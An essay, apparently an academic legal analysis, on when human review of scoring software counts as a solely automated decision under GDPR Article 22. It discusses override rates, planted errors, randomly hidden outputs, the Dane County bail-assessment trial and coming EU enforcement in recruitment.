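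EU lawmakers have already accepted a similar uncertainty in the AI Act. A system in one of the Act's listed sensitive areas can avoid the rules for high-risk systems if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider judges whether this exemption applies, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Palmiotto finds the provision unclear and expects providers to struggle with it, so it is a precedent for an influence test but gives little guidance on how to apply one.

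An organisation near the threshold could also treat its process as automated from the start. That is easy in the UK, where it would have to provide safeguards. In the EU, a public body would usually need a law authorising the decisions, and the Austrian employment service may not have one.

The present criteria are also less certain than they look. Most of the British employers in the ICO's review thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested otherwise.

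### The burden of proof

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate compliance, including that they process data lawfully. A bank that takes a prohibited decision processes data unlawfully, so there is a good argument that it must show its decisions fall outside the prohibition. The bank could respond that Article 5 concerns compliance with rules that apply, and that the complainant must first establish that Article 22 applies.

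The organisation would need very different evidence for each test. A changed-outcome test requires only the outputs and the final decisions, while a weighing test requires notes on individual cases, written at the time. A reliance test requires some idea of what staff would have decided without the score, which few organisations have. The changed-outcome test is therefore the easiest to prove, but it also disadvantages the careful official most.

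When a company buys scores from an outside supplier, the prohibition applies to the supplier, but the customer holds the records. In their discussion of the AI Act, Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that a system's provider and the organisation using it may be joint controllers, who share responsibility under the GDPR. If a court accepted the same for a credit agency and a bank, neither could easily answer a complaint by saying the other was responsible. But the suggestion is based on the provider's duties to design for human oversight, and it is uncertain whether it would apply to a company that only sells scores.

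### Bringing decision support under the rule

Organisations buy scoring systems because they want the scores to influence decisions. A test based on influence might therefore catch every useful system. The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* separates automated decisions from decision support, where the system only supports a human decision-maker, and critics can fairly ask what an influence test would leave in the decision-support category.

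Davis and Schwemer accept that money-laundering checks and the screening of job, welfare and visa applications might fall under Article 22 despite human involvement, and that organisations would have more decisions to explain. Article 22 would still apply only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, so it would not normally cover software that assigns files to caseworkers.

Whether a system meets the threshold also depends on how heavily the decision-maker relies on it. Binns and Veale, in a passage Palmiotto quotes, describe decision support as "one source of information amongst others under consideration". An employer who sees a candidate's score but does not use it to filter candidates uses the score this way. But use can change while the software stays the same. The employer might get twice as many applications next year and start with the highest scores, and the system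 would then have crossed the threshold without anyone deciding that it should.

How much harm a broad threshold does depends on what the law requires of decisions that cross it. In the EU, a careful lender whose decisions came under the rule would need an exception, whereas in the UK it would usually need only to provide safeguards. As a modest example of a safeguard, Hoofnagle and colleagues describe an insurer whose customers can telephone and ask a human to reconsider an automated decision. A lender whose employees already weigh each case could offer the same at little cost.

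A wide threshold is therefore easier to defend if it leads to safeguards rather than a prohibition. If the Commission's original Omnibus proposal had survived, it would have removed one of the better arguments against applying Article 22 to decisions that a person signs.

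## Measuring how far a machine output decides

An official who reads 300 files and agrees with the software every time is hard to classify because nobody knows what she would have decided without it. Her employer could find out by hiding some of the recommendations from her, but few organisations do this. They can usually calculate the override rate, but that only measures how often officials reject a recommendation.

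### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose a benefits office's software recommends 200 refusals, of which 20 are wrong, and three reviewers each decide all 200 cases. Reviewer A reverses 18 of the wrong refusals and 2 of the correct ones. Reviewer B reverses none. Reviewer C reverses 20 at random, on average 2 wrong refusals and 18 correct ones.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong refusals reversed | Right refusals reversed | Wrong decisions at the end |
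|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 of 180 (1%) | 4 |
| B | 0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 20 |
| C | 10% | about 2 of 20 (10%) | about 18 of 180 (10%) | about 36 |

A and C have the same override rate, but A catches 90% of the errors and C about 10%. C also ends up with more wrong decisions than B, who never intervened. C reverses right and wrong refusals equally often, which shows that his overrides have nothing to do with the merits of the case.

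A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If only 2 of the 200 refusals were wrong, a perfect reviewer would override 1% of them and look almost the same as B. The very low rates in the Polish job centres and Catalan prisons therefore mean little without an estimate of how often the software was wrong.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about people checking AI systems that write and test software, proposes comparing the reviewer's override rate with the machine's error rate. It holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". This test is too strict for small batches. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a batch of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no errors, and a perfect reviewer would override nothing. The comparison also assumes that a reviewer could have spotted the errors. If the 20 wrong refusals all result from something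 missing from the file, such as a record of a hospital stay, a careful reader may miss every one.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the corresponding point that high rates do not necessarily indicate good oversight. It recommends combining the figures with qualitative reviews of individual cases, and examining why reviewers rejected outputs and how long they spent. A case review would expose C quickly, because he could not explain his choices.

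### Routine agreement as a warning sign

The ICO has been telling organisations since April 2019 to watch for reviewers like B. In *Automated Decision Making*, a post on the ICO's website, Binns and Gallo explained how a system meant to support human decisions could end up making them, and named automation bias as one cause. According to the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, they advised that regular monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system's outputs and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed them. These reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated.

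The ICO's AI guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, still calls analysing why and how often reviewers accept or reject outputs a key part of monitoring. If the results go beyond an organisation's target levels, the organisation might temporarily increase human scrutiny, or make sure it has a lawful basis and safeguards in case the decisions are in fact automated. The ICO doesn't suggest what those levels should be.

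Under this advice, routine agreement alone does not make a decision solely automated. It raises a question that the reviewer or her employer can answer with evidence of how she assessed the cases. This is fair to the official with 300 files if she kept notes. But the advice would miss C, because his 10% override rate would never raise the question.

### Planting errors

The benefits office could distinguish between its reviewers only because the example specifies which refusals were wrong. A real office rarely knows this, but it can plant errors, as the bank could in its old files, and mix them with ordinary work to see which reviewers catch them.

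*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents on programming tasks, distinguishes perceived oversight (how careful and successful people thought they were), behavioural oversight (whether they looked for evidence beyond what the agent first gave them) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with a defect the researchers had planted). The regulators' conduct criteria mostly concern behaviour, so a reviewer could meet them by opening every document, feel confident throughout, and still miss a planted error.

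The researchers planted obvious defects in some tasks and hidden ones in others. An office testing its reviewers would need both kinds. A reviewer who catches a recommendation to refuse someone as too young, when the date of birth on the first page shows she is old enough, may still miss that the software counted one month's income twice.

The office also has to count how often reviewers reverse correct recommendations, since someone who reversed everything would catch every planted error. It needs to plant many errors, because a reviewer who catches nine out of ten might have a true catch rate anywhere between roughly 55% and almost 100%. A short test can therefore identify a very inattentive reviewer but can't rank the others.

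*Human review*, a page of the ICO's audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organisation provides deliberately misleading information, apparently to see whether reviewers disagree with the AI. The page says this ensures that the reviewer's input is meaningful, which overstates what an occasional test can do. The ICO also expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them.

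### Recording a judgment before the output appears

Planted errors show whether a reviewer catches mistakes, but not how strongly ordinary outputs influence her. To measure that influence, the organisation needs to know her judgment before she saw the output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists known remedies for rubber-stamping, including having reviewers make an independent judgment before they see the recommendation, asking them to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements.

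The bank in the loan example can use the two recorded judgments to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far an employee moves from her first estimate towards the score.

Suppose a bank employee reads a loan application and scores it 40, where the pass mark is 50. She then sees that the software scored it 80, and changes her score to 70. The weight she gave the software's score is (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.75. She moved three quarters of the way to the software's score, and so approves a loan she would have refused.

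The same weight can leave the outcome unchanged. If she starts at 10, sees a score of 30 and ends at 25, the weight is again 0.75, but the bank would refuse the applicant at either 10 or 25. An influence test concerns outcomes, so the bank should also count how often the initial and final judgments fall on opposite sides of 50. The weight is also unreliable when the score is close to the initial estimate. An employee who goes from 50 to 53 after seeing a score of 51 has a weight of 3, and if the score equals her initial estimate, the weight is undefined.

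This measurement depends on honest first estimates. A hurried employee can type 50 every time, but this would be easy to detect because her estimates would not vary with the files. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests tracking the share of decisions with an earlier judgment on record and how often that judgment differs from the machine's.

Asking for an estimate in every case takes time, so the bank might ask in one case out of 20. But an employee who has to give an estimate will probably read that file more carefully than the other 19, so the sample would make her look more independent than she normally is.

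### Hiding the output at random

An organisation can measure influence without asking reviewers for estimates at all. The software assesses every applicant, but the system shows the result for only a randomly chosen half of them. The influence of a recommendation to refuse is then:

influence = P(refusal | output says refuse) − P(refusal | no output)

P is the probability of a refusal in the circumstances given after the vertical line. Both terms must cover only applicants whom the software would refuse. Otherwise the group without an output would include many good applicants, and the difference would look far too large.

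Suppose the software would refuse 200 applicants. Employees see the recommendation for 100 of them and refuse 95. They don't see it for the other 100 and refuse 70. The influence is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

The software accounts for about a quarter of the refusals, despite the 95% agreement rate, because employees would have refused most of these people anyway. At another bank with the same agreement rate, employees might refuse 95 people with the recommendation and 94 without it, so the recommendation would change almost nothing. The official with 300 files could be in the same position as the employees at either bank.

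This is the figure that the reliance test needs, though no court has said how many points would be enough.

### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes such an experiment on real decisions, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that the researchers believed was the first of its kind in criminal justice. It concerned the hearing shortly after an arrest, at which a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or to demand cash bail.

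The judge could receive a risk assessment called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses a person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond, but the judge may ignore the recommendation.

A clerk gave each case a number in order of arrival. Staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and the recommendation only for even-numbered cases. Nobody else knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not steer cases into one group. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's work, family or record.

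Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge gave a signature bond to 705 of the 943 people in the group without the printout and 705 of the 948 in the group with it.

That looks like no influence at all, but the overall total conceals two opposite effects. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the counts separately for each recommendation, which makes it possible to apply the formula above:

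| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge saw the PSA | Cash bail when the judge did not | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | +8.3 points |
| Signature bond | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | −3.4 points |

Seeing a recommendation of cash bail made the judge more likely to impose it, and seeing a recommendation of a signature bond made the judge less likely to impose cash bail. The judge agreed with the PSA about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 8.3-point figure rests on fewer cases and is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to about 16 points.

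The override rate would have given a very different impression. The judge rejected 162 of the 335 cash bail recommendations he or she saw, or 48%. An inspector would be unlikely to suspect such a reviewer of deferring to the machine, yet those recommendations probably still changed about one decision in twelve.

Although the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) influenced the judge's decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's error rate with and without it. Following the PSA alone would have been worse, mainly because more people who would not have offended would have faced cash bail.

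A judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may learn how it works and apply the same reasoning to the rest, which would make its influence look smaller than it is. The same problem could arise in any office that used this design. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume this does not happen, and limit the analysis to first arrests to make the assumption more credible. The measured effect may also depend on who the judge is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated different judges on the Dane County data to examine how their responses to the PSA change the estimate.

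*Triage Score* (2026) describes a later trial in four Utah counties, where the judges' work was closer to a loan officer's. The judges made their first decision about release from a file in an online system, without a live hearing, so the researchers could observe everything the judges saw, which they could not do in Wisconsin. The researchers randomised by person, so someone arrested twice stayed in the same group.

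The method also works outside courts. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, some of the 1,400 professionals received recommendations and others did not, although their decisions affected no real applicants.

### High influence without bias

Justified reliance can produce as large an influence as automation bias, so a large influence does not prove bias. If all 25 of the extra applicants the bank refused would have defaulted, the employees were right to let the score change their minds, and a regulator who treated the 25 points as proof of bias would penalise the bank for using a good system sensibly.

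To tell the two apart, the bank has to know whether the extra refusals were right, but it can't observe whether someone it refused would have repaid. Randomisation largely solves this problem because chance alone decides who is in which group, so the two groups should be alike. Without the score, employees lent to 30 of the 100 applicants. Say 24 of them repaid and 6 defaulted. With the score, employees lent to only 5, and all 5 repaid. Showing the score therefore led employees to refuse about 19 applicants who would have repaid (24 − 5) and 6 who would have defaulted, so most of its influence harmed applicants who deserved a loan.

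If instead 7 of the 30 people who got a loan without the score had repaid and 23 had defaulted, showing the score would have prevented 23 bad loans and 2 good ones. The influence would still be 25 points, but it would look like justified reliance.

The bank never learns whether the 70 people whom employees refused without seeing the score would have repaid, so it can't calculate the total number of mistakes in either group. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that it can still calculate the difference between the two totals if showing the score affects the applicant only through the decision. Whether 19 lost loans outweigh 6 avoided defaults then depends on how much worse a default is than a wrong refusal, and the bank and the applicant will probably disagree about that.

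Regulators sometimes infer automation bias from frequent agreement with a tool, without establishing whether the tool changed the decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, discusses one such tool in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Durham's police used it from 2017 to classify suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers frequently followed it, which the paper calls "a classic case of automation bias". But the officers might have reached the same view without the tool, or the tool might have been reliable enough to follow.

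The EDPS also defines effective oversight as having a positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. This is a sensible goal, but it doesn't test whether a person took the decision. Reviewer C has a large impact on outcomes but would not meet this definition, because the impact is bad. A diligent reviewer of excellent software would also struggle to show a positive impact, because there would be almost nothing to correct.

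### Quotas of pointless overrides

Organisations have a reason to adjust their reviews to reach any figure that decides whether Article 22 applies. If regulators expected an override rate of 10%, the office with 200 refusals could tell its reviewers to reverse 20. If the software had made only 2 mistakes, reviewers who caught both would still have to reverse 18 correct refusals, leaving the office with 18 wrong decisions instead of 2.

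Planted errors are harder to game in this way, because a reviewer who reversed files at random would catch them no more often than she reversed correct recommendations. Where the output is hidden in randomly chosen cases, staff could lower its measured influence by ignoring it in the others, even when it is right. An organisation would therefore be better off reporting influence together with accuracy, and a regulator would have little reason to set a target for influence alone.

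### From a group to one person

All of these measures describe groups, which limits their use under Article 22 because it protects individuals. If the influence at the bank is 25 points, one of the 95 refused applicants still cannot tell from that figure whether the score changed her outcome.

In the experiment, at least 25 of the 95 refused applicants would have received a loan without the score. The number could be slightly higher, because the score may also have led employees to approve a few applicants they would otherwise have refused, but it can't exceed 30, the number who got a loan without the score. If we know nothing else about her, the chance that she was refused because of the score is therefore between 26% and 32%, which is substantial but not enough to prove her case.

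An average override rate can also hide large differences between groups of candidates, as with the hiring manager in the ICO's report. Suppose she departs from the software's recommendation for 12 of 40 candidates scored green and for none of the other 260. Her override rate is 4% overall but 30% for the green candidates. An employer can see this at no extra cost by splitting the figures by score.

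Group figures still have a legitimate use in individual cases. The Court of Justice relied on one in *SCHUFA* when it accepted that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases. The EDPS proposes a presumption of automation where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning the organisation would treat the system as if it operated on its own. The EDPS says this is not a legal interpretation, and the presumption is meant to improve oversight, not to trigger the rights in Article 22.

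A legal presumption could work similarly. If influence were high or the catch rate poor, a regulator would treat the refusals as solely automated unless the bank produced evidence that someone had assessed the particular file. The ICO's advice on routine agreement already has roughly this structure. The presumption would help the applicant most where the bank has no records, which is also where she is least able to prove anything herself.

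### Testing with false outputs

If a reviewer misses a refusal planted as a test and the office sends the letter, a real person loses a benefit. Attaching a false score to a real applicant would also be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The office can avoid both problems by using invented or closed cases, or by holding back every tested decision until someone has checked it. Invented cases are safer but need to be convincing.

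Testing reviewers with planted faults also involves deceiving them. An employer can reduce the deception by announcing that tests take place without saying when, which may help keep reviewers alert. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planted faults partly to keep reviewers in the habit of checking. However, staff may begin to distrust correct outputs.

Hiding outputs raises fewer difficulties because nobody receives false information. The applicant gets the decision a person would have made without the software. But if the software is much better than its reviewers, the group without it receives worse decisions until the trial ends. When Harvard's review board approved the Wisconsin trial, nobody knew whether the PSA improved decisions.

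### Systems that beat their reviewers

Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018) argue in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* that meaningful human input becomes very hard when an organisation expects a system to outperform people, because routinely disagreeing with the system would be "at best arbitrary and at worst, harmful". They infer that such systems would always count as solely automated under the regulators' approach.

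Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer, working alone, in 15%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The software is wrong and the reviewer right in 8.5% of cases (0.10 × 0.85), and the reverse happens in 13.5% (0.90 × 0.15). So when the two disagree, the reviewer is right only about 39% of the time. If she knows this, she should defer, and the better she understands the system, the less she will override it.

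However, the calculation treats all disagreements alike. A reviewer who has telephoned the applicant and learned about the hospital stay has information the software lacks, and in such cases she may well be right far more than 39% of the time. If she steps in only when she has that kind of information, she can improve on the software's results even though it is more accurate than she is on average. The Allegheny call staff seem to have done something similar. Veale and colleagues see their point as a reason to build systems whose results people can add to.

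The Wisconsin judge did better than the PSA alone, but the PSA is a simple formula and the judge had information it lacked. As systems improve and use more of the file, reviewers will probably have something to add in fewer cases. This raises the question of whether Article 22 should require human input that would make decisions worse. An influence test doesn't require such input. The bank can follow its excellent score, but it has to accept that its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards.

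One of those safeguards is human intervention, but Veale and colleagues note that the person who reviews a contested decision must also give meaningful input, or the reviewed decision is open to the same challenge. An applicant's best chance at that stage is to supply a fact the software did not have.

They also asked how an organisation or regulator could tell whether human input was meaningful, and how to document it for the person affected. They found a partial answer in French law, which in some cases requires administrative bodies to tell people "the degree and the mode of contribution" of the algorithm to a decision. An influence figure is one way to express the degree. A claimant would learn far more from "The recommendation changes about one refusal in four" than from a statement that the software supports the official.

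### The 2027 enforcement action

European authorities will soon have an opportunity to ask for such figures. On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the topic of its sixth coordinated enforcement action, which will start during 2027. National authorities join voluntarily. The action will focus on tools that screen candidates, including those that use AI, and on the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision and the related right of access.

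Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* describes a warning from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, to a company that planned to use AI to analyse, score and rank CVs. The company said a human would always take the final decision. The AEPD replied that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion that the output has not predetermined. It issued the warning before the company had introduced the tool, so there were no decisions to examine.

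The companies that authorities look at in 2027 will mostly have such decisions. If an employer has kept the scores and outcomes, an authority can calculate how often managers departed from the tool in each score band, and time stamps may show how long they spent on rejected candidates. Very few employers will have hidden scores at random or planted wrong ones. To find out whether a tool predetermines the result, an authority could ask an employer to hide the scores for part of its next recruitment round and compare who gets an interview.
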